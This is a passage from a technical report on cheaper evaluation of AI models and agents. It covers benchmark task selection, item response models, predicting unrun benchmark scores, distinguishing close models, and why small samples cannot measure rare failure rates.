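| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 14 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 86 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.36 | −0.19 |

On the first four benchmarks, random tasks ranked agents almost as well as the rule did on average. The rule helped much more on the other four, though it kept too few SciCode tasks to be useful. When too few tasks remain, Ndzomga suggests widening the range to 25–75%, then to 15–85% if necessary.

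The rule also needs some complete runs to start with. Ndzomga considers five to ten agents enough for a first estimate and about fifteen enough for a stable one. With only five, a task that half of all agents can complete has a 38% chance of falling outside the range by luck, because it stays inside only if two or three of the five complete it.

The chosen tasks continued to rank agents well on Terminal-Bench over three and a half months, when 51 new agents arrived, many with unfamiliar scaffolds. But a large jump in capability can make tasks of medium difficulty easy. Ndzomga therefore recommends occasionally running the full benchmark, and selecting tasks again if the rank correlation falls below 0.75.

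The rule is meant for ranking, and Asgari and colleagues show that it can estimate success rates badly. They ran the 20% of tasks whose past pass rates were closest to 50% and took the plain average of the results. On SWE-bench Verified, the median error was 12.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for random tasks. The rule did worse than random sampling on eight of the ten benchmarks. Ndzomga advises reporting only rankings, or converting the results to full scores with a regression.

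Cost may also fall by a smaller percentage than the number of tasks. Ndzomga estimates that the rule removes 44% to 70% of the tasks on benchmarks where it works, and assumes that cost falls in proportion. But in the test by Asgari and colleagues, 100 middling tasks from SWE-bench Verified cost $63, while 100 random ones cost $45.

### Spreading the budget over kinds of task

Asgari and colleagues also tested 13 selection methods that need no past results. Category Partition, the best of them for estimating success rates, sorts tasks by features such as the code repository, the length of the description and whether it includes an error message, then takes one task from each category in turn. With 20% of the tasks, it had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it cut the cost of testing GPT 5.2 Codex from $225 to $47, and its estimate was 0.8 points off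 the success rate on the full benchmark.

These results are less convincing than they look. Category Partition always picks the same tasks, so a lucky or unlucky selection affects every agent on a benchmark, whereas the figures for random sampling are averages over 100 draws. On USACO, Category Partition's median error was 13.8 points, against 4.2 for random tasks. Taking one task from each category also gives small categories too much weight unless the tester corrects for their size.

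### How the scaffold limits old results

An agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as its model. The scaffold determines which tools and instructions the model gets, how long it can work and whether it retries after a failure. For example, all earlier agents may have failed a task because their scaffolds cut off long error messages. A scaffold that shows the whole message could make the task easy for the same models, and the recorded difficulty would then be too high.

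Ndzomga measured this by predicting full scores with ridge regression, using the best selection method for each benchmark. When the test left out one agent at a time, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores. When it left out every agent with a given scaffold, they explained 65%, while the rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. A change that helps all the new agents by a similar amount makes their predicted scores less accurate but doesn't alter their order.

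Scaffolds are probably not the only cause. Leaving out a random fifth of the agents reduced the figure even further, to 54%. On most of these benchmarks, a fifth is only three to eight agents, too few for a stable measurement.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, try to make old results reusable by estimating separate abilities for the model and the scaffold. In their version of the Rasch model, the chance that model $m$ with scaffold $s$ completes task $j$ is

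$$p_{msj} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m+\theta_s-\beta_j)}},$$

where $\beta_j$ is the task's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 62% chance on a task of difficulty 1 if its scaffold adds 0.5, and a 38% chance if its scaffold subtracts 0.5. Results for a model in one scaffold and for that scaffold with other models can therefore predict how an untested combination will do.

For tasks that no agent has attempted, the team predicts difficulty from the problem statement, the reference solution, the tests and the code repository. A language model rates each task on 15 features, and an embedding model turns the task's text into numbers. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based on all this material predicted success clearly better than those based on the problem statement alone.

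The table shows how well the method predicts individual successes and failures, measured by AUC. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The baseline uses only average success rates. The last column gives scores for an item response model fitted to all the results, including those it is tested on.

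| What is new | Benchmark | Baseline | Ge and colleagues | Fitted to all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Tasks | GSO (speeding up programs) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Model and scaffold combination | SWE-bench Verified | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Model and scaffold combination | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
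| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Predictions for new combinations were nearly as good as the fitted model's. However, the baseline already reached 0.85 on SWE-bench Verified using only each task's past pass rate, because some tasks are easy or hard for almost every agent. Predictions for a whole new benchmark were much weaker.

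Ge and colleagues also used the predicted ability as the starting point for an adaptive test of 30 new combinations on SWE-bench Verified. Before any tasks were run, the average error in ability was 0.79, enough to turn a true 50% chance of success into an estimate of 69%. Without the prediction, it took about ten random tasks to reach the same error, and after about 40 tasks the starting point hardly mattered. At the team's estimate of $350 to $500 for all 500 tasks, ten tasks cost only $7 to $10. The saving would be larger on benchmarks where each task costs more.

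The method can't handle a model or scaffold missing from the earlier results, such as a newly released model. It also assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally. Ge and colleagues warn that this may stop being true as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

### How many tasks settle a comparison

A developer often wants to know only whether one agent is better than another. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed completed benchmark results in many different orders to check how soon a partial run would lead to the same conclusion as the full one.

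After each partial run, the test had three possible results: the agent had the required lead, it did not, or the question remained open. A verdict either way required at least 95% of random resamples of the completed tasks to agree. The completed tasks also had to cover every group, such as each code repository, roughly in proportion to its size. Huang counted a share of the tasks as sufficient if the rate of each kind of wrong verdict was at most 5% and at most 25% of comparisons remained open.

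| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of agents | Needed to detect any lead | Lead of more than 5 points | Lead of more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 585 | 153 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 6 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | About 500 | 78 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 276 | More than 95% | 55% | 35% |

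With a quarter of SWE-bench Verified, the test gave few wrong results but left 94% of comparisons undecided. The coverage rule is a more likely cause than close scores, which can't explain most of these cases because 54 of the 78 pairs differed by more than 10 points on the full benchmark. On SWE-bench Lite, relaxing the rule by one task per repository made 75% of the tasks enough to detect any lead.

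The resampling rule is also stricter than necessary near the end of a benchmark, because it doesn't account for how few tasks remain. Suppose two agents have completed 285 of 300 tasks and got different results on a fifth of them. The rule requires a lead of about 4.4 points to pick the better agent, but a 2-point lead would almost certainly hold through the last 15 tasks. Huang's percentages therefore partly reflect the rule's strictness, and a different rule could need fewer tasks.

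They are still a useful check, because rank correlation can be high while many pairs are reversed. In Ndzomga's tests, even the best selection methods reversed about 10% of pairs when the scaffold was new.

Running the cheapest tasks first is a risky way to save money. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much as a full run, but it never covered all three kinds of customer service in the required proportions. It also missed four of the five cases in which one agent led by more than 5 points. Huang had only four agents for this test, so the exact error rate is uncertain.

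### Predicting scores on benchmarks nobody ran

Developers can save even more by skipping whole benchmarks and predicting their scores from others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores (23.3%) were available. Their method, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores using only overall benchmark scores, so it doesn't need results for individual items.

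BenchPress first applies the logit transform to percentage scores, then rescales each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The predicted value for model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\hat x_{mb} = \bar x + (\bar x_m-\bar x) + (\bar x_b-\bar x) + u_m^{\top}v_b.$$

The first three terms combine the overall average with how far the model and the benchmark lie from it. The last term adjusts for the specific pair of model and benchmark, using two numbers for each model ($u_m$) and two for each benchmark ($v_b$). The software fits the model numbers by ridge regression while holding the benchmark numbers fixed, then does the reverse, and alternates until the values converge.

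If a model is on average 0.8 standard deviations above the others, the overall and benchmark averages are 0, and the last term adds 0.1, then its predicted value is 0.9. If the benchmark's logit scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a predicted value of 0.9 converts back to a score of 71%.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two numbers because using more made their predictions of hidden scores worse. The strongest pattern in the completed table was general capability, meaning that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on all of them. A second pattern separated benchmarks by field, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition maths and web search towards the other.

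When half of each model's known scores were hidden, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points, compared with 10.0 for predicting each benchmark's average. Part of this error comes from the data, since different testing software alone can shift a score by more than 5 points. BenchPress put 84% of model pairs in the right order on a given benchmark, and 92% of pairs whose scores differed by at least 5 points.

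A median is less sensitive to the largest errors than a mean, so it isn't comparable with the mean errors reported for item-selection methods. The range that should contain the true score 90% of the time was about 27 points wide. For a predicted score of 70%, that range could run from about 56% to 84%.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for a small set of benchmarks that predicts the others. The best five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which gave a median error of 3.9 points. A cheaper set of five gave an error of 4.5 points. Both figures are optimistic, because the team chose the sets using the same scores it tested them on, and counted the error as zero for any benchmark a model had already run.

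Counting known scores as perfect predictions matters most in their test on new models. They predicted the scores of each of 27 models using only data from models released earlier and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. But a typical model had only 34 scores. With ten of them counted as perfect, the reported median is close to the 29th percentile of the errors on the remaining 24.

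### Which benchmarks are hard to predict

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found larger errors on benchmarks that had a wide spread of scores, few tested models or no closely correlated neighbour. Removing other benchmarks in the same category made no clear difference, so a benchmark's most useful neighbour may be in another category.

They also tried to predict each benchmark from the single benchmark most correlated with it. A safety suite was hardest to predict, with a correlation of 0.62 to its closest match, followed by MRCR v1 (0.68), which tests whether models can find information in long documents. HealthBench, OmniDocBench (reading documents) and ComplexFuncBench (using software tools) were also among the five hardest. Some apparent matches came from only five models, and in such a small group nearly any two benchmarks can look related if some of the models are stronger overall.

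BenchPress also makes larger errors on models unlike any others in the table, on weaker models and on those with few known scores. A tester can use these warning signs to decide which benchmarks to run. For the fifth of predictions that the team estimated to be most reliable, the median error was only 1.8 points. Ling and colleagues likewise advise directly running the parts of a suite that can't be predicted reliably, because relationships between benchmarks may not hold for new models.

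Using models' saved answers as well as their overall scores can make benchmark predictions more accurate. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, compare models by how similarly they respond to similar questions, even if they never answered the same ones. This suits public archives such as Every Eval Ever, where 59% of model pairs have no benchmark in common. Adding these comparisons to a method that fills in missing scores reduced the method's average error from 9.6 to 6.9 points on data from that archive, but only from 10.5 to 10.0 on HELM.

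### What a predicted score cannot reveal

A predicted score can only reflect relationships between benchmark scores seen in earlier models. If two new models have the same scores on the benchmarks they were tested on, BenchPress gives them the same predictions on all the others. One of them may have learned a new skill or become worse at refusing dangerous requests, but the predictions will differ only if that change affects its score on a benchmark it was tested on.

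Leaked test questions distort these predictions, as they do in item response theory, because an inflated score on MMLU-Pro also raises a model's predicted scores on other benchmarks. Running those benchmarks could show that the predictions are too high. Unlike prediction, it would also produce answers that a developer could read to find out where the model fails.

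## When a small subset can be trusted and when it cannot

Most of the savings described so far depend on the assumption that a new model will succeed and fail on roughly the same items as earlier models. This assumption may hold well enough to place a model in the right part of a leaderboard, but not to decide which of two similar models is better. It is least likely to hold for a model that is much stronger than all earlier ones.

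### Telling similar models apart

Yauney and colleagues judge a subset by the smallest accuracy gap at which it orders two models correctly at least 80% of the time, which they call the minimum detectable ability difference (MDAD). To calculate it, they sort all pairs of target models into bins half a percentage point wide, according to the gap between their full scores. For each bin $B$, they find the share of pairs that the subset orders correctly,

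$$\text{agreement}(B) = P\left(\hat Z_1 > \hat Z_2 \mid Z_1 - Z_2 \in B\right),$$

where model 1 is the one with the higher full score. The MDAD is the centre of the lowest bin in which this share reaches 0.8. The threshold is a convention from power analysis, the branch of statistics that works out how large a study must be to detect an effect.

The study compared anchor points, tinyBenchmarks and two other selection methods with two kinds of random sampling. Each of 50 trials randomly split the models into sources and targets, with 300 source models in the main results. The last column gives the smallest gap that any method could reliably detect with 10 items.

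| Benchmark | Items | Models | Smallest detectable gap with 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10,631 | 366 | 3 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 470 | 3.5 points |
| BIG-bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 5,761 | 470 | 6 points |
| GPQA | 448 | 470 | 6.5 points |

The paper's abstract gives 4 points for BIG-bench Hard, but its detailed results give 6. Anchor points did much better than the other methods at this size. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points and random sampling needed a gap of 20.

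Ties probably explain part of the difference, because they count as failures in this measure. Ten equally weighted items allow only 11 scores. If two equally good models get different results on 30% of all items, they will tie on 10 random items 23% of the time. Anchor points have unequal weights, so exact ties are rarer.

Anchor points improve little with extra items, so random sampling becomes competitive with the selection methods at about 250 items on the three larger benchmarks and at 200 on GPQA. With 500 MMLU items, tinyBenchmarks and random sampling both have an MDAD of 2 points.

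Models of the same size are especially hard to separate. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method had an MDAD of at least 5 points, and 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. A subset of that size therefore orders about half of the pairs correctly less than 80% of the time, though it may still get most of them right. Even with 1,000 items, most methods had an MDAD of 2 points, and 21% of the pairs were closer than that.

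A subset can have a high rank correlation with the full benchmark and still fail to distinguish close models, because most pairs on a leaderboard are easy to order. Suppose ten models form five pairs, with 1 point between the two models in each pair and 10 points between neighbouring pairs. Only five of the 45 possible comparisons are between models in the same pair. A subset that orders the other 40 correctly and those five at random has an average Kendall's tau of 0.89.

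The correlation also depends on how widely the models' scores are spread. With 10 anchor points, tau was 0.73 on BIG-bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA, yet the MDAD was about 6 points on both. Accuracies ranged from 25% to 75% on BIG-bench Hard but only from 21% to 45% on GPQA, so more pairs of models on BIG-bench Hard were far enough apart to order reliably.

This also helps explain why small subsets often identify the best model correctly, as Perlitz and colleagues observed. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the top one was more than 5 points ahead of two thirds of the others, while a model in the middle of the ranking was that far from only a third.

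Subsets chosen from one half of a benchmark predicted how models ranked on the other half almost as well as on the half they came from, so the selection methods had not just overfit to particular questions. But the source and target models in these trials came from the same pool, so it is still unclear how well the methods work for models unlike any in it.

### What happens when the new model is stronger

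Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods for predicting benchmark scores from a subset of items. They used 19 benchmarks, with results from more than 80 models on each. Eighteen were language benchmarks, and the other was ImageNet, a set of 50,000 images to classify. Five of the methods were already in use, including random sampling, anchor points and gp-IRT. The team added six others, such as ridge regression on randomly chosen items.

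The models were split into sources and targets in two ways. For interpolation, a random three quarters of the models served as sources and the rest as targets. For extrapolation, the weaker half served as sources and the top 30% as targets. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks and 100 repetitions.

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
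|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items, ridge regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Lasso regression | 3.6 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Anchor points, weighted | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor points, predictor | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
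| Random items, prediction plus correction | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

When the target models resembled the source models, ridge regression on 50 random items had a lower error than gp-IRT or either anchor-point method. Searching through 10,000 subsets reduced that error only slightly. But when the target models were stronger than the source models, the same regression had almost three times the error of a plain average, and using 200 items instead of 50 barely reduced it.

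A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the source models' full scores average 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that a score on 50 random items has a standard error of 7 points. Most of the variation in subset scores is then noise, so the best linear prediction starts at 40% and moves only about a third of the way towards the subset score. This is sensible for a model similar to the source models, but a much stronger model that scores 70% on both the subset and the full benchmark gets a predicted score of about 50%.

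The weighted anchor score and gp-IRT held up better because they use the target model's real answers more directly, but neither outperformed a plain average on stronger models.

The last method in the table, which Zhang, Dorner and Hardt call augmented inverse propensity weighting, is a form of the prediction-plus-correction estimate described earlier. For each target, it fits a ridge regression that predicts the target's result on an item from the source models' results on that item. With 50 items, it had a lower error than a plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks even for stronger models. The error was 13% lower on average, which a plain average could match with about 1.3 times as many items. With 200 items, the error was only 2% lower.

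The team also concludes that no method beats a plain average with twice as many items, even on similar models. Their averaged results contradict this for similar models, where regression on 50 items had an error of 2.9 points, against 3.3 for a plain average of 100. The claim holds for stronger models, where the best method with 50 items had an error of 4.0 points, against 3.1 for a plain average of 100.

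To check whether similarity was the cause, they measured how often each target agreed with the source models beyond what chance would produce:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two models that each have 80% accuracy would agree on 68% of items by chance, so if they agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5. The team averaged this similarity over all the source models.

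Almost every method except plain random sampling, including prediction plus correction, tended to have larger errors for target models with low similarity. On ImageNet, prediction plus correction with 50 images did better on average than a plain average over 100 images, but worse for the least similar models.

### Why other studies report smaller errors

The studies that introduced these methods mostly used easier tests. Kipnis and colleagues drew their test models from the same collection as their source models, and the newer models that Polo and colleagues tested were released over only a few weeks or months. Newer models are also not necessarily stronger, because many of those submitted to public leaderboards are small models or variants of existing ones, with scores well within the range of earlier results.

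The extrapolation test, however, is harsher than what most testers will face, because it excludes the top half of models from the sources. A developer can normally include the strongest models already released. In another test on ImageNet, where all the sources were below 80% accuracy, regression outperformed a plain average for targets similar to the sources, but its estimates were much worse for targets above that range. Estimating the score of a new model is therefore much less risky when it is slightly better than the best source model than when it is far better.

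Bowyer and colleagues dispute the finding that selection hardly matters. They used leaderboard results that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt had processed, and compared against two of that team's methods as baselines. With 30 source models, 10% of the items and the same regression, mRMR's selection outperformed the best of 10,000 random subsets.

Careful selection can therefore do better than random selection, at least with few source models and a subset of 10% of the items. For MMLU-Pro, that is about 1,200 items, far more than the 50 in the other team's main test. Their reply does not address stronger models, because its source models covered the whole range of scores.

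### How many models an item response model needs

Human exams typically have far more candidates than questions, while a benchmark may have thousands of items and results from only a few dozen models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examined how this affects the fitted parameters. They generated artificial response matrices using realistic abilities and item parameters taken from six benchmarks. Because they knew the true parameters, they could check how well the fitting software recovered them.

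The 18,000 simulated conditions covered three common versions of item response theory and four ways of fitting them. Marginal maximum likelihood averages over each test-taker's possible abilities. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters, which is slow, and variational inference is a faster approximation. The fourth method trains a neural network.

The older methods could become too slow to run on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle them gave unreliable item parameters and model rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Both conditions are common. For example, a set of source models may contain a cluster of small open models and another of frontier models, with few in between.

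The effect of having few models is easy to estimate for a single item. Suppose an item has average difficulty and a true discrimination of 1, and the source models' abilities follow a bell curve. Even if the software knew every ability exactly, the standard errors would be:

| Source models | Standard error of difficulty | Standard error of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
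| 400 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

With data from 30 models, an item whose true discrimination is 1 could easily get an estimate of 0.5 or 1.5. Fisher information depends on the square of discrimination, so when a model's ability equals the item's difficulty, the item would look nine times as informative at 1.5 as at 0.5. A method that keeps the items with the highest estimated information will therefore tend to pick items whose discrimination it has overestimated.

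The artificial answers in Jiang and colleagues' study follow an item response model exactly, so the errors come only from fitting the model. Real answers can also violate the model's assumption of independence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that this can happen even when a language model has no memory of the other questions, because two questions may depend on a shared factor besides general ability.

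Testers can look for such violations with person-fit statistics, which measure how unusual a set of answers is for a test-taker of the estimated ability. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones would fit poorly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a summary of results from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, includes these statistics among its tools for auditing benchmarks. A poor fit is a good reason to run more randomly chosen items before relying on a predicted score.

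### Reusing a subset in another language

Item parameters can change even when the language models stay the same. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted separate item response models to translated versions of MGSM (250 maths problems in 11 languages) and Global MMLU (400 questions in each of seven languages). About 100 instruction-tuned models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, answered each benchmark.

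Item difficulty carried over moderately well between languages, with an average rank correlation of about 0.5 across language pairs on both benchmarks. The correlation for discrimination was only about 0.1. Within one language, parameters fitted to separate halves of the models agreed strongly, so noise from a small sample does not fully explain the low correlation.

The team also looked for individual items whose difficulty had changed. They first adjusted for the overall difficulty of each language, using the items with the most stable difficulty ranks as a reference. Averaged across languages, 48% of the maths problems and 32% of the Global MMLU questions were still significantly easier or harder than in English. In Swahili, 69% of the Global MMLU questions were.

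They then chose the most informative half of the items in one language and used those items to rank models in another. The table shows the median rank correlation between these rankings and those from the full benchmark in the second language, for models left out of the fitting.

| Parameters used to choose items | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (Rasch model) | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Difficulty and discrimination | 0.96 | 0.78 |
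| Difficulty, discrimination and guessing | 0.96 | 0.73 |

On the maths problems, the choice of item response model made almost no difference, and within a single language a random half of the items already reached about 0.96. On Global MMLU, the simplest item response model did best, but choosing items by their average accuracy, without any such model, worked just as well. These subsets contain half of each benchmark, so much smaller ones may transfer less well.

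For a translated benchmark, Dhar and colleagues recommend checking the subset in every language and screening individual items. Their results also give a reason to ignore item discrimination when choosing items to share across languages.

### Losing sight of a model's weaknesses

A subset can give an accurate overall score and ranking without showing a developer which skills to improve. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores and Rankings*, measured this loss of information on eight multilingual benchmarks with results from 40 to 42 models. They used an automatic tagger to sort the items into up to 35 groups by the ability they test, then checked how many of each model's three weakest groups a subset could identify.

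With 10% of the items, the results were:

| Method | Rank correlation with full benchmark | Weakest groups identified | Average error in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.94 | 41% | 1.3 points |
| Anchor points | 0.93 | 63% | 1.9 points |
| tinyBenchmarks | 0.96 | 63% | 1.3 points |
| DiagAnchor | 0.94 | 72% | 1.7 points |

Random sampling estimated the overall score well but missed more than half of the weakest groups. If a group contains 20 items, a 10% sample includes two of them on average and none 12% of the time. With two items marked right or wrong, the group score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

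Liu and colleagues' method, DiagAnchor, first reserves one item for each group, if the budget allows. It divides the rest of the budget in proportion to the square root of group size, so a group of 400 items gets about four times as many as a group of 25, instead of 16 times. Within each group, it clusters items by the source models' results and picks one near the centre of each cluster.

DiagAnchor then predicts the target's results on the untested items. Its first prediction for every item is a weighted average of the source models' results, with more weight on models whose answers agree more closely with the target's. It then corrects the prediction for each untested item using the error on the most similar tested item. For example, if the first prediction is 0.6 for a tested item that the target gets right, it is 0.4 too low, so DiagAnchor adds 0.4 to the predictions for similar untested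 items, up to a maximum of 1.

With only 1% of the items, DiagAnchor identified 60% of the weakest groups, slightly fewer than anchor points did. When Liu and colleagues held out the ten newest models and used only earlier ones as sources, DiagAnchor's lead over the best competing method at 10% of the items fell from 9.0 percentage points to 4.8.

The figures depend on the full benchmark reliably identifying a model's weaknesses. Some groups contain so few items that even a complete run gives an uncertain score, and in the main check the tagger put about one item in eight in the wrong group. Some of the groups that a subset "missed" may therefore not have been real weaknesses.

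### How many items to run

The right number of items depends on the decision. To order two models, a tester can run both on the same $n$ random items. If exactly one of the models is right on a share $d$ of all items, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. Putting them in the right order 80% of the time requires the true gap $g$ to be at least 0.84 standard errors, which gives

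$$n \approx \frac{0.7\,d}{g^2}.$$

When $d$ is 30%, this formula gives detectable gaps of 6.5 points for 50 items and 4.6 points for 100. Yauney and colleagues measured 6.6 and 4.4 points on MMLU-Pro. The table uses the same value of $d$, with a small allowance for ties. Its score rows are for a model that is 70% accurate and use a 95% margin of error.

| Purpose | Random items | If the model resembles the source models |
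|---|---|---|
| Order two models 10 points apart | About 30 | 10 anchor points may be enough |
| Order two models 5 points apart | About 100 | 50 anchor points may be enough |
| Order two models 2 points apart | About 550 | Selection helps little |
| Order two models 1 point apart | About 2,200 | Run the full benchmark if possible |
| Estimate a score to within 5 points | About 320 | About 100 selected items with gp-IRT or a regression |
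| Estimate the score on each skill to within 10 points | About 80 per skill | Fewer, with a method that covers every skill |

The random column is the safer guide for a model that may be much stronger than the source models, though prediction plus correction may somewhat reduce the number of items needed. Ordering two models correctly 95% of the time takes almost four times as many items as ordering them correctly 80% of the time. With a 2-point gap, reaching 95% takes about 2,000 items, more than many benchmarks contain. Ling and colleagues also warn that separating close models may take almost the full benchmark.

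## Why these methods do not measure rare failures

The methods described so far estimate a model's capability as a score or a rank. Someone who uses a model for routine work, such as answering billing questions at a bank, usually knows that it can do the task and wants to know how often it gets it wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's capabilities frontier, the hardest tasks it can do, from its reliability frontier, the hardest tasks it can do consistently without error. A model may solve graduate-level problems and still make occasional mistakes in primary-school arithmetic.

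Models now reach the top of new benchmarks quickly, so the question of reliability comes up sooner than it used to. On FrontierMath, which consists of extremely hard maths problems, the best score rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* On OSWorld, which consists of simple computer tasks, it rose from 24.5% to 72.6%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the FrontierMath score at 94% by September 2026. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark hardly separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, older ones more often than newer.

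Vendrow and colleagues describe a typical life cycle in which models start below 50% on a benchmark and level off at around 90–95%, and developers then move on to a harder one. The remaining errors get little attention because people assume they come from faulty questions, so developers have little incentive to get from 95% to 100%.

### Why small failure rates matter

Models with accuracies of 99.9% and 99.999% differ by about 0.1 percentage points, so they look tied on a leaderboard. Over a million requests, the first fails 1,000 times and the second 10 times. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, give refusing harmful requests as an example of a task where this hundredfold difference matters.

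Small failure rates also add up within a single long task. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. An agent that is 99.9% reliable per step finishes without a mistake 37% of the time, while one that is 99.999% reliable does so 99% of the time. Real agents can often notice and repair a mistake, so these figures exaggerate the harm, but the gap between the two agents would still be large.

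### Too few questions to see a failure

If a model fails a share $p$ of questions, the chance that it passes all $n questions in a random sample is $(1-p)^n$. With a failure rate of 0.1% and 100 questions, this chance is about 90%. A tester would usually see a perfect score. In most other cases, the tester would see one failure and estimate a failure rate of 1%, which is ten times too high.

A perfect score still rules out high failure rates. The highest rate that would produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time satisfies

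$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The usual standard error is zero when every answer is correct, which wrongly implies that the failure rate is known exactly.

| Random questions | Chance of no failures at a rate of 0.1% | Chance of no failures at a rate of 0.001% | Upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect score |
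|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99.9% | 3% |
| 1,319 (GSM8K test set) | 27% | 98.7% | 0.23% |
| 14,000 (about the size of MMLU) | Almost 0% | 87% | 0.02% |
| 300,000 | Almost 0% | 5% | 0.001% |

Even the full GSM8K test set is therefore too small to measure rare failures. A model that fails 0.1% of such questions would make 1.3 mistakes on average, and a model that fails 0.001% would make 0.013. A perfect score would not show which model was being tested, because the less reliable one also gets a perfect score 27% of the time. A single mistake would suggest the less reliable model, but a tester who did not already know the two possible rates could conclude only that the true rate was probably between 0.002% and 0.4%.

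Measuring a small failure rate takes far more questions than putting an upper limit on it. With $n$ questions and a small failure rate $p$, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{np}$ times the rate, so reducing it to a tenth of the rate takes about $100/p$ questions. That is 100,000 questions for a rate of 0.1% and 10 million for a rate of 0.001%, a figure Kim and colleagues also calculate. Ten million is about 700 times the number of questions in MMLU.

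Kim and colleagues measured such rates for small models on variations of single GSM8K problems, using a method described in the next section. On one problem, with a majority vote over 16 answers, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the variations and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.0614%. Both were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 2.4 times as often. If the models failed at these rates across all of GSM8K, and their failures were independent, both would get a perfect score on the test set 32% of the time. By the formula for comparing two models, ranking them correctly 80% of the time would take at least 4,700 questions, more than three times the size of the test set.

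Asking a model each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions 100 times would produce 131,900 answers. These would show how often the model answers those questions incorrectly, but they would provide little evidence about kinds of questions that aren't in the test set.

### How each method breaks down near 100%

All the methods in this report use too few questions to measure rare failures reliably. Most also have a feature that makes them less sensitive to these failures than a random sample of the same size.

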